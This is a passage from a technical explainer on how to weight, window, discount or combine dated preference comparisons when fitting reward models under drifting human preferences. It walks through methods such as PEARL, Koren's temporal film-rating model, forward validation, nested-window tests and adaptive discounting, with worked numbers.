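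| Weighting | Squared error, drifting feature | Squared error, nine fixed features | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.250 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
| Common window of 2,000 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.17 |
| Window of 928 for the drifting feature, archive for the rest | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

More than half of the common window's squared error comes from features that never changed, and the window is also too long for the one feature that did. Separate windows reduce the mean squared error to a third of the common window's, but the developer has to know which feature is drifting.

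Uniform discounting causes a different problem when a feature stops appearing in new comparisons. Engineers call this problem estimator windup and encountered it in recursive least squares, a regression that updates its estimates after each observation. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) explains that uniform discounting removes old information about every parameter, while new data replace it only for the parameters they involve.

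Suppose a feature appears in every comparison, then disappears for 30 days. With a discount factor of 0.99785, which matches the 928-comparison window, the old comparisons then have a combined weight of about 0.7. The next comparison involving the feature has a weight of 1, so one rater's answer outweighs all the earlier data. If the preference follows a random walk, its uncertainty should grow by the same amount with each comparison. Discounting instead multiplies the uncertainty each time, which greatly overstates it after a long gap.

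The remedy is to discount old information only in the directions that the newest observation informs, as *SIFt-RLS* (2024) does. For example, an observation that depends only on the sum of the first two parameters provides no information about their difference or about a third parameter. The method therefore discounts the old information about the sum and keeps the rest unchanged.

This prevents windup but doesn't help much with the ten-feature example. If accuracy matters in every comparison, a method that forgets whatever it observes will keep discounting earlier data about accuracy, even though the preference for accuracy hasn't changed. To keep that information, the method needs some indication of which preferences have changed.

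### PEARL: forgetting where predictions fail

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses prediction errors as that sign. Its system chooses one of several language-model responses for a user and receives the user's rating of only that response. It therefore has to balance choosing the response with the highest predicted rating against trying others to learn more.

A small neural network predicts the ratings and represents each combination of user and response as a list of 128 features. A matrix records how uncertain the system is about each direction in this 128-dimensional space. The system then works in four steps:

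1. It picks the response with the highest total of predicted rating and exploration bonus. The bonus is larger for uncertain directions and for users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly.
2. After the user rates the response, it lowers the uncertainty along that response's direction, as standard methods do.
3. If the prediction error was larger than the user's running average, it raises the uncertainty along the same direction, in proportion to the squared error. A cap stops the uncertainty from exceeding its starting level.
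4. At intervals, it retrains the network on the latest 2,000 ratings.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that this method is more efficient than uniform discounting when preferences change in only s of d directions. To restore the same amount of uncertainty along the changed directions, uniform discounting must add about d/s times as much in total, or roughly 25 times as much when 5 of 128 directions change. The calculation assumes that the uncertainty is spread evenly and that the method adds it only along the changed directions. In practice, the method adds it along the features of a whole response, which mix changed and unchanged preferences. It also does this after about 40% of interactions, so an error doesn't have to be very unusual to trigger it.

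The last step limits how much PEARL can improve a reward estimate, because the uncertainty matrix affects which responses the system tries, while the predictions come from a network trained on an ordinary sliding window. A developer with a fixed archive of comparisons can't choose new responses to try, and would have to change the method before using it to decide which old comparisons to keep.

### The PRISM test

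Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested the system on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. They kept 5,011 interactions that had four candidate responses with clearly different ratings, and rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1. After training on half of each user's data, they simulated drift by reversing all the ratings of randomly chosen users, so that those users' favourite responses became their least favourite. Each method then went through the interactions ten times. These are the average ratings of the chosen responses on the tenth pass, with half the users reversed.

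| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Resetting all uncertainty when average errors are high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without step 3 | 0.616 |
| Uniform discounting, factor 0.999 | 0.614 |
| Always picking the highest prediction | 0.601 |
| Uniform discounting, factor 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Sliding window of 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |
| Sliding window of 200 interactions | 0.544 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

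PEARL scored 0.03 to 0.10 higher on the rating scale than the windowed and discounted methods. Without drift, it scored 0.681, compared with 0.684 for always picking the highest prediction, so the extra exploration barely lowered its score.

The results are weaker evidence for forgetting by feature than for adapting to individual users. When a user's preferences change in the test, they all reverse at once. The drift is partial only because other users don't change at all. The test doesn't include the motivating case, in which someone wants longer answers but values accuracy as before. A separate simulation with ten users also reversed every preference.

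The sliding windows were also at a disadvantage because they could hold little of any one user's history. Even the longest, at 1,000 interactions, averaged less than one interaction per user. Longer windows scored better, but none longer than 1,000 was tested. Mild uniform discounting did about as well as PEARL without step 3, which suggests that the choice of window length explains much of the 10-point lead.

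The results also depend heavily on the repeated passes. After the first pass with half the users reversed, PEARL scored 0.544 and the version without step 3 scored 0.547. At the same stage, always picking the highest prediction beat PEARL by 1.3 points with a quarter of users reversed but trailed it by 4.7 with three quarters reversed. Real users don't return ten times with the same prompts and candidate responses, so the first pass is arguably closer to normal use.

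In a test with more gradual drift, the preferences of three quarters of the users reversed over three passes and then stayed fixed. PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of always picking the highest prediction but only 0.2 points ahead of the version without step 3. Nearly all of the 3.6-point lead came from exploring more for users whose preferences it predicted badly. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy didn't test drift that continues indefinitely, which they consider unrealistic. Selective forgetting remains sensible, but this experiment doesn't measure how much it would save when only some features drift.

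### Keeping old data and modelling the change

Film ratings provided evidence against uniform forgetting as early as 2009. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) used more than 100 million dated ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films over six years. The task was to predict each customer's later ratings from earlier ones.

Koren tried exponential discounting at many rates with two types of model. With both, predictions improved as the discounting became weaker and were best with none, even though customers' tastes and use of the star scale changed. The paper gives no error figures for these trials, so we don't know how much discounting hurt accuracy.

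Much of this is because there is little data per person. The average customer had about 200 ratings, and Koren's largest models gave each customer 200 taste coefficients. With about one rating per coefficient, the best window can easily be longer than the archive. Old ratings also contain information that doesn't go out of date. If many people liked the same two films in the same month, the films probably have something in common, however long ago that month was. Discounting old ratings discards this evidence along with the outdated tastes.

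Koren therefore kept every rating at full weight and let parts of the model change with time:

- A film's general popularity could differ between periods of about ten weeks.
- A customer's average rating could follow a trend and also vary from day to day.
- A customer's tastes could change in the same two ways.
- A film's own characteristics stayed fixed, so ratings from all six years helped to estimate them.

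The daily terms absorb passing moods, which leaves a cleaner estimate of lasting taste. With 200 coefficients per customer, accounting for time reduced the typical prediction error from 0.891 stars to 0.880. A time-aware model with only 10 coefficients had an error of 0.897, lower than the 0.901 of a simpler fixed model with 200.

Discounting can still be useful inside such a model. Koren's second approach predicts a rating from the same customer's ratings of related films, and one rating influences another less the further apart in time they are. So two ratings from the same week in 2001 remain strong evidence about how the films are related. This reduced the error from 0.900 to 0.889.

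The gains might be smaller for reward models. In a simple version without individual tastes, allowing for changes in the films' popularity reduced the error from 0.980 to 0.977, and also allowing for changes in how each customer used the star scale reduced it to 0.961. A comparison between two responses already removes such changes of scale, as it did for the stricter voters on Chatbot Arena. Drift in relative preferences remains, and Koren describes it as the hardest kind to capture.

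For comparisons, the equivalent is to fit all the data and add a time-dependent term for each feature that might drift. In the ten-feature example, using a straight-line trend for the drifting feature and fixed coefficients for the other nine gives a typical error of 0.07 logits, compared with 0.10 for separate windows and 0.17 for a common window. The advantage depends on the drift staying steady. The developer also has to choose the right feature, because a fixed coefficient for a drifting feature lags as much as the pooled estimate.

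## Choosing the window when the drift rate is unknown

The best window length depends on how fast preferences drift, which a developer with an archive of dated comparisons usually doesn't know. A rough estimate is enough, since doubling or halving the assumed drift rate raises the typical error by only about a tenth. Without knowing the rate, the developer can test several windows on later comparisons, lengthen the window until old and new answers disagree, or combine several estimates.

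### Scoring windows on later comparisons

The most direct test is forward validation, which repeats the developer's real task at earlier dates:

1. Choose some candidate lengths, such as 100, 200, 400 and so on.
2. For each of many past days, fit every candidate to comparisons made before that day.
3. Score each fit on that day's comparisons.
4. Average the scores, pick the length with the best average, and refit it to the latest data.

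Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the fitted probability of the rater's actual choice, is a suitable score. Near an even split, an error of e logits in the estimated gap adds about e²/8 to the average log loss, so the window with the lowest expected log loss also has the lowest mean squared error. Accuracy is much worse at distinguishing between windows. On day 100 of the running example, nearly every window shorter than the archive predicts A and is right 62% of the time.

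If people will use the model a month after its fitting data ends, the developer should leave a month between that data and the scored day. Otherwise the test measures lag at the wrong date.

### Why random hold-outs favour the pool

Developers more often hold out a random sample of comparisons from the whole archive. This sample has the same mix of dates as the pool, so even when preferences drift, the pooled estimate is the single gap that best predicts it. The table gives the expected log loss for two estimates made on day 100.

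| Estimate | Random hold-out | New comparisons on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled (0.00) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Window of 928 (0.454) | 0.719 | 0.664 |

The true present gap, +0.5, would score 0.724 on the random hold-out, worse than either estimate. A larger hold-out sample would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

Random hold-outs are also misleading when the model includes the date. When a comparison from day 60 is held out, the training set still contains comparisons from days 59 and 61, so the test measures how well the model fills gaps in the past. A smoother does that well, but on the last day of the archive it has no later data to use.

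### Noisy scores and changing drift

Forward validation estimates the right quantity, but its scores are noisy. In the running example, a window of 928 comparisons has an expected log loss only 0.0005 lower than a window twice as long, while the difference between their losses on a single comparison has a standard deviation of about 0.033. The developer would need to score about 15,000 comparisons before the better window led by two standard errors, but the archive holds only 10,000. Distinguishing the best window from the pool on day 100 takes only about 220 comparisons. Forward validation can therefore rule out very poor window lengths, but it ranks the good ones mostly by chance.

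The scores also come from past data, so they can be slow to show that a different window has become better. Suppose the gap has been constant for a long time and then starts to rise by 0.01 logits a day. The developer has been adding up scores for 90 days, during which a window of 6,400 comparisons did slightly better than one of 928. The longer window still has the better total for almost four weeks after the drift begins, and by then its estimate is about 0.2 logits too low. Using only recent scores would shorten this delay but make the scores noisier, so the developer has to choose a window for the scores as well.

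### Comparing nested windows

Another approach is to compare estimates from windows of different lengths. If preferences haven't changed, the latest 400 comparisons and the latest 800 should give the same gap apart from noise. A developer can therefore start with a short window and keep doubling it until the new estimate differs from the previous one by more than noise explains, then use the shorter of those two windows.

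The size of that noise is known. The latest 2r comparisons include the latest r, so the two estimates share half their data, and their difference has a standard deviation of

σ/√(2r)

Under steady drift of v per comparison, a window of 2r comparisons lags r/2 comparisons further behind than a window of r, so their estimates differ by vr/2 on average. Each doubling of r doubles this difference and reduces the noise by a factor of 1.41, so drift that is undetectable with short windows eventually becomes detectable with longer ones.

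The table works through one set of estimates that the running example could produce on day 100. The limit is two standard deviations, and the last column gives the chance, across all possible sets of answers, that the difference exceeds this limit.

| Windows compared | Estimates | Difference | Limit | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 0.61, 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 5% |
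| 200 and 400 | 0.45, 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 400 and 800 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 5% |
| 800 and 1,600 | 0.48, 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 12% |
| 1,600 and 3,200 | 0.43, 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 60% |
| 3,200 and 6,400 | 0.34, 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 | Nearly 100% |

The first four differences are within their limits and the fifth isn't, so the developer keeps 1,600 comparisons and estimates the gap at 0.43. Across all possible sets of answers, the procedure ends at 1,600 comparisons in 46% of cases, at 3,200 in 30% and at 800 in 10%. In the remaining 14%, a false alarm stops it at 400 or fewer.

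The overall typical error is about 0.15 logits, compared with 0.08 for a developer who knows the drift rate and 0.50 for the pooled estimate. The rare false alarms contribute about half of the mean squared error, because they leave the developer with very little data. Starting at 400 comparisons instead of 100 reduces the typical error to 0.12. Raising the limit to three standard deviations nearly eliminates false alarms, but then the procedure continues to 3,200 comparisons three times out of four.

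### Drift too small to detect

Under steady drift, the expected difference reaches two standard deviations when r = (8σ²/v²)^(1/3), which is about 1.6 times the best window length at any drift rate. The method therefore works without an estimate of the drift, because drift becomes detectable at roughly the window length where it starts to harm the estimate.

However, the archive has to be long enough for that. With 10,000 comparisons, the largest possible test checks the latest 5,000 against the full set. The expected difference reaches two standard deviations only if the gap moved by at least 0.16 logits (about four percentage points of vote share) over the 100 days. If it moved by exactly that much, the test would miss it about half the time. Pooling is best only for changes below about 0.03 logits, so finding no difference is weak evidence for pooling, as with a trend test.

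The more recent a sudden jump is, the larger it must be for the expected difference to reach the limit. One day after the jump, when the latest 100 comparisons were all made after it, the jump must be about 0.57 logits. After 16 days, 0.14 logits is enough.

### What the theory guarantees

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) prove in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* that a doubling procedure of this kind does nearly as well as choosing the window with knowledge of the drift. The error from a window of r observations comes from noise, which is of order 1/√r, and from drift, which they measure as the largest distance between the present distribution and any distribution in the window. With high probability, the algorithm's error is at most a constant times the smallest sum of these two terms over all r, apart from a very slowly growing logarithmic term. If nothing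 drifts, the error falls as 1/√N, as it does for the pooled estimate.

The proof never estimates the drift, which is often impossible with one observation per date. It covers two cases:

- If the estimates from r and 2r observations are close, doubling the window adds little drift error, and the reduction in noise makes up for it.
- If they are far apart, some distribution among the latest 2r must differ from the present one by more than the noise. Every longer window includes that distribution too, so none of them can be much better.

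Mazzetto and Upfal also show that no algorithm can do better in general by more than a constant factor. Their algorithm can outperform one that sets its window from a known maximum drift rate, because preferences may change quickly but stay close to where they started. In one of their examples, the distribution changes by Δ at every step but only alternates between nearby states. A rule based on the drift rate would use about Δ^(−2/3) observations, whereas the adaptive algorithm can use the whole archive.

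In practice, the constants can make the threshold too high. For a vote share and a 5% chance of failure, the paper's threshold for comparing 4,096 observations with 8,192 is about 26 percentage points. The expected difference in the running example is only 5 points, so the algorithm would choose a window of 8,192 comparisons and produce an estimate 0.4 logits too low. The guarantee describes how the error scales as data accumulate, but a developer with 10,000 comparisons would do better with a limit of two or three standard deviations.

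For a model with many parameters, the algorithm must find the largest difference between the two windows across all functions the model could learn. For classifiers, Mazzetto and Upfal find it by flipping the labels in the newer half of the window and training on both halves together. If preferences have reversed, the flipped labels agree with the old ones and a classifier can fit them all, but if preferences haven't changed, the labels contradict each other and no classifier predicts them well. Finding the best classifier exactly is infeasible for many models, including large neural networks. An approximation is enough if its accuracy has a known bound, but neural-network training rarely provides one.

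### The largest admissible window

*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Huang and Wang, 2023) compares predictions instead of parameters, which suits reward models better. The method fits the model to a long window and a shorter one, then measures the loss of both fits on the shorter window's data. The long window fails the test if its fit is worse by more than a threshold. The method chooses the largest window that passes this test against every shorter candidate.

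In the paper's logistic regression example, which includes the Bradley-Terry model, the threshold is proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of comparisons in the shorter window. For a single gap near an even split, the two-standard-deviation limit used above corresponds to an extra loss of 1/r per comparison when the window doubles from r to 2r.

Huang and Wang's rule can recover from a false alarm. In the doubling procedure, one chance difference at 200 comparisons ends the search. Under their rule, a window of 1,600 can be admissible even when a window of 400 isn't, if the longer window's fit predicts all the shorter windows well. The rule can also admit the longer window when preferences changed for a few days and then changed back.

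The more efficient version loses part of this advantage because it saves memory by deleting everything older than the chosen window. The window can then grow by only one period each time a new period arrives, so a false alarm has lasting effects. A developer who stores the whole archive and refits once a month has little reason to delete anything.

The guarantee divides the history into stretches within which preferences move by no more than the noise in a fit to that stretch, and treats each stretch as stable. For losses such as the logistic loss, the total excess loss is proportional to the number of stretches, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this by more than such factors. If preferences can move by up to one standard error within a stretch, the running example divides into about 14 stretches of 740 comparisons each. A gap that moves up and down by tiny amounts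 counts as one stretch, whereas the window rule of Cheung and colleagues adds up all of these movements.

Huang and Wang's method did about as well as the best fixed window, which was 30 days, when tested on daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria. When used to set nurse staffing from weekly emergency visits for vomiting in New York, it had 3% to 64% lower costs than the fixed windows. But Huang and Wang set the threshold's constant by hand, at 10 for electricity, 5 for staffing, and 0.3 and 0.5 in two simulations. The losses have different units, which explains some of the variation, but the paper gives no rule for choosing the constant from data. Preference data have an advantage here because the Bradley-Terry model gives the noise variance of an answer.

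### Choosing how many scores to average

Han and colleagues use nested comparisons to decide how far back to average validation scores, the choice that made forward validation slow to react. To compare two models, they take the difference between the models' losses on each validation example. This removes the noise that comes from some examples being harder than others. For each look-back length k they then calculate two quantities:

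- The noise in the average difference over the latest k periods, estimated from the spread of the scores.
- A bias estimate, which is the largest gap between that average and the average over any shorter period, after subtracting the noise in both. If the noise explains the whole gap, the bias estimate is zero.

The method chooses the k with the smallest sum, then selects the model with the lower average loss over that period. The error in the estimated difference between the two models is within a logarithmic factor of the error at the best possible k. More than two candidates are compared in a knockout tournament, so ten windows need nine comparisons.

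In one test, Han and colleagues estimated the weekly share of machine-learning papers that concerned deep learning, which drifted slowly over 200 weeks. They had five candidate models, each averaging a different number of weeks, and only five validation papers a week to choose between them. In a second test, they predicted prices in 211,432 Dubai apartment sales, where the market changed more abruptly. The table compares their method with averaging the scores over a fixed number of periods. The two error columns have different units.

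| Periods of scores averaged | Excess error, paper topics (thousandths) | Error, apartment prices |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive method never had the lowest error, and on paper topics its excess error was about 40% higher than that of the best fixed window, which was 64 periods. But a 64-period window was one of the worst choices for the apartments. The adaptive method avoided the worst errors on both datasets without requiring anyone to know what kind of drift to expect.

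### Adjusting the discount from prediction errors

With exponential discounting, a developer can change the discount factor as data arrive. If the estimate lags, its predictions get worse, and the extra error indicates how fast the target is moving. Singh developed a recent version of this idea for regression with a pull towards earlier estimates. Write ω = 1−γ for the forgetting rate. The cube-root rule for the best rate under steady drift then reads

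ω* = (4ν²/c')^(1/3)

where ν is the drift per observation, measured by its effect on predictions, and c' is the noise variance times the effective number of coefficients. For a single gap with no pull towards earlier estimates, c' is σ² and ν is v. In the running example this gives ω* = 0.00215, the same discount factor as before.

Singh estimates the drift in four steps:

1. Keep two running averages of the squared prediction error, a fast one with a memory of about 30 observations and a slow one with a memory of 20,000.
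2. Subtract the slow average from the fast one. The slow average represents the normal noise level, so what remains is the excess error E.
3. At forgetting rate ω, random error in the estimate accounts for c'ω/(2−ω) of the excess and lag for ν²/ω². Subtract the first part from E and multiply the rest by ω² to get ν². If the result is negative, set it to zero.
4. Put a smoothed value of ν² into the formula for ω*, and keep the result between 0.0005 and 0.05.

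Faster forgetting makes the estimate noisier, which increases the prediction errors. Without the subtraction in step 3, the method would treat this noise as more drift and forget even faster, adding still more noise.

The method assumes steady drift, but it still works reasonably well when the drift is a random walk. If the changes are random with variance q per observation, lag accounts for about q/(2ω) of the excess, and repeating the steps converges to a forgetting rate 1.41 times the best one. This adds only about 6% to the mean squared error, according to the earlier formula for a wrong memory length.

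Singh tested the method on 27 simulated settings, each with 128 coefficients, 10,000 observations and five runs. The table gives mean squared errors averaged over all runs.

| Method | Error | Source of its settings |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.215 | Best on the test data |
| Older adaptive discount | 0.267 | Best on the test data |
| Singh's main method | 0.306 | One configuration throughout |
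| Fixed discount factor, 0.99 | 0.342 | Best on the test data |
| Kalman filter | 1.69 | Data from before the test |

The averages are too imprecise to distinguish differences smaller than about 0.05, so the advantage over a well-chosen fixed discount is uncertain. The two Kalman rows use the same filter, which has the lowest error when tuned on the test data and the highest when tuned beforehand, as a developer would have to do in practice. On four representative settings, removing the automatic adjustment of ω from Singh's method almost tripled its error.

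On hourly electricity use for three customers, the method with the same configuration had an error 4–17% higher than the best fixed discount chosen in hindsight. The gap widened to 37% for predictions 12 hours ahead. Electricity use changed smoothly enough that a long fixed memory was nearly ideal, and adapting the discount only added noise.

None of these tests used preference data, which cause a difficulty that ordinary regression doesn't. The noise in an answer depends on the reward gap. A perfect prediction has an expected squared error of 0.25 when raters split evenly, but 0.235 at a gap of 0.5. Lag and random error in the best discounted fit add less than 0.0004 to the expected squared error. In the second half of the running example, raters move away from an even split and their answers become easier to predict, so the fast average tends to fall below the slow one. The method then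 estimates zero drift while the gap is still rising.

The signed errors are safer to use because under steady drift they average to a constant bias at any noise level. With the best discount factor, the predictions are too low by about 1.1 percentage points. A developer needs roughly 8,000 comparisons to distinguish this bias from zero, so the discount factor for a single gap can adjust only slowly.

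### Combining an old estimate with a new one

A developer doesn't have to choose one window. Suppose an estimate from old data has bias b and variance V_old, while an independent estimate from new data has no bias and variance V_new. If the old estimate gets weight w and the new one 1−w, then

mean squared error = w²(b² + V_old) + (1−w)² V_new

Setting the slope with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the old estimate:

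w = V_new / (b² + V_old + V_new)

In the running example, the old estimate (the pool) has a bias of roughly 0.5 and a standard deviation of roughly 0.02, and the new one (the last day alone) has a standard deviation of roughly 0.2. With these figures, the weight on the old estimate, w, is 0.04/0.2904, or about 0.14. The combination has a typical error of 0.186, slightly lower than the 0.2 of the last day alone. If the old estimate had no bias, its weight would be 0.99.

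The developer doesn't know b, but the two estimates provide some evidence about it. The expected square of their difference is b² + V_old + V_new, which is the denominator of the formula. A simple rule is therefore to set the old estimate's weight to V_new divided by the squared difference, capped at 1. This works like the nested-window test, except that the weight on old data falls gradually as the disagreement grows instead of dropping to zero at a limit. The rule is noisy. In this example the difference will often be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, which gives the old estimate a weight between 0.44 and 0.08.

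Combining helps most after a jump. Suppose the gap jumped by 0.2 logits two days ago, after 98 days without change. The table compares four ways to estimate the gap, assuming the developer knows when the jump happened and its size.

| Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 comparisons | 0.197 |
| The 200 since the jump | 0.141 |
| Best single window, 267 comparisons | 0.132 |
| Best combination, with weight 0.33 on the old data | 0.116 |

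The best single window includes 67 comparisons from before the jump. For a jump of size D that happened j comparisons ago, the best length is j/(1 − σ²/(2D²j)), which is always longer than the time since the jump. If j is less than σ²/(2D²), the best single window is the whole archive. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007) studied the same trade-off in economic forecasting in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks*. They showed that using data from before a break, a sudden change in a regression's coefficients, can be optimal for forecasting.

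Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts*, derive the best windows and combining weights for such breaks. A recursive forecast uses all past data, like the pool, and a rolling forecast uses a window. In their simulations and economic examples, combining the two often improves accuracy. In the working-paper version, Clark and McCracken (2004) add that the recursive forecast alone is often hard to beat. Pulling the rolling estimates towards the recursive ones gave nearly the same accuracy when the recursive forecast was best, and captured most of the available improvement when the relationships were unstable.

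In the working paper's simulations, forecasts that used the true date of the break but estimated its size were about as accurate as forecasts that used the true date and size. Accuracy fell when the date had to be estimated too. A developer who records when the rater pool, the guidelines or the website changed has candidate dates and can test each one by comparing the votes before and after it.

Under steady drift, combining the best window with the older data doesn't help. In the running example, the estimate from the 928-comparison window is already 0.046 logits too low, and the older comparisons would pull it lower. The formula above assumes that the new estimate is unbiased, so it would give the old data a small positive weight, but the best weight is slightly negative, which amounts to extrapolating the trend.

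Averaging several windows requires no knowledge of the drift. In the running example, the plain average of the estimates from 100, 200, 400 and so on up to 6,400 comparisons has a typical error of 0.114 logits. That is worse than the best window's 0.080 but better than the doubling procedure's 0.15, because averaging can't lose most of the data to a false alarm. The loss in accuracy compared with the best choice is greatest when preferences are stable, because the short windows then only add noise. The average then has a typical error of 0.068, compared with 0.020 for the pool.

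The weights can also depend on how well each window has predicted recent data. Singh tried this with several discount factors and a fixed starting estimate, with an average error of 0.358 across the 27 settings. Adding the self-adjusting method to the mixture reduced the error to 0.297, about the same as that method's error on its own (0.306).

In a reward model with many features, the best weight on old data differs between features. The estimate for a feature can use nearly all the old data if its old and new coefficients agree, but should rely mainly on recent comparisons if they disagree. Weighting each feature separately has the same aim as forgetting by direction, but a developer can do it after training by comparing two fits. With hundreds of features, some coefficients will disagree by chance, so the estimated biases are more reliable if the developer averages them over groups of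 related features, such as those that measure length.
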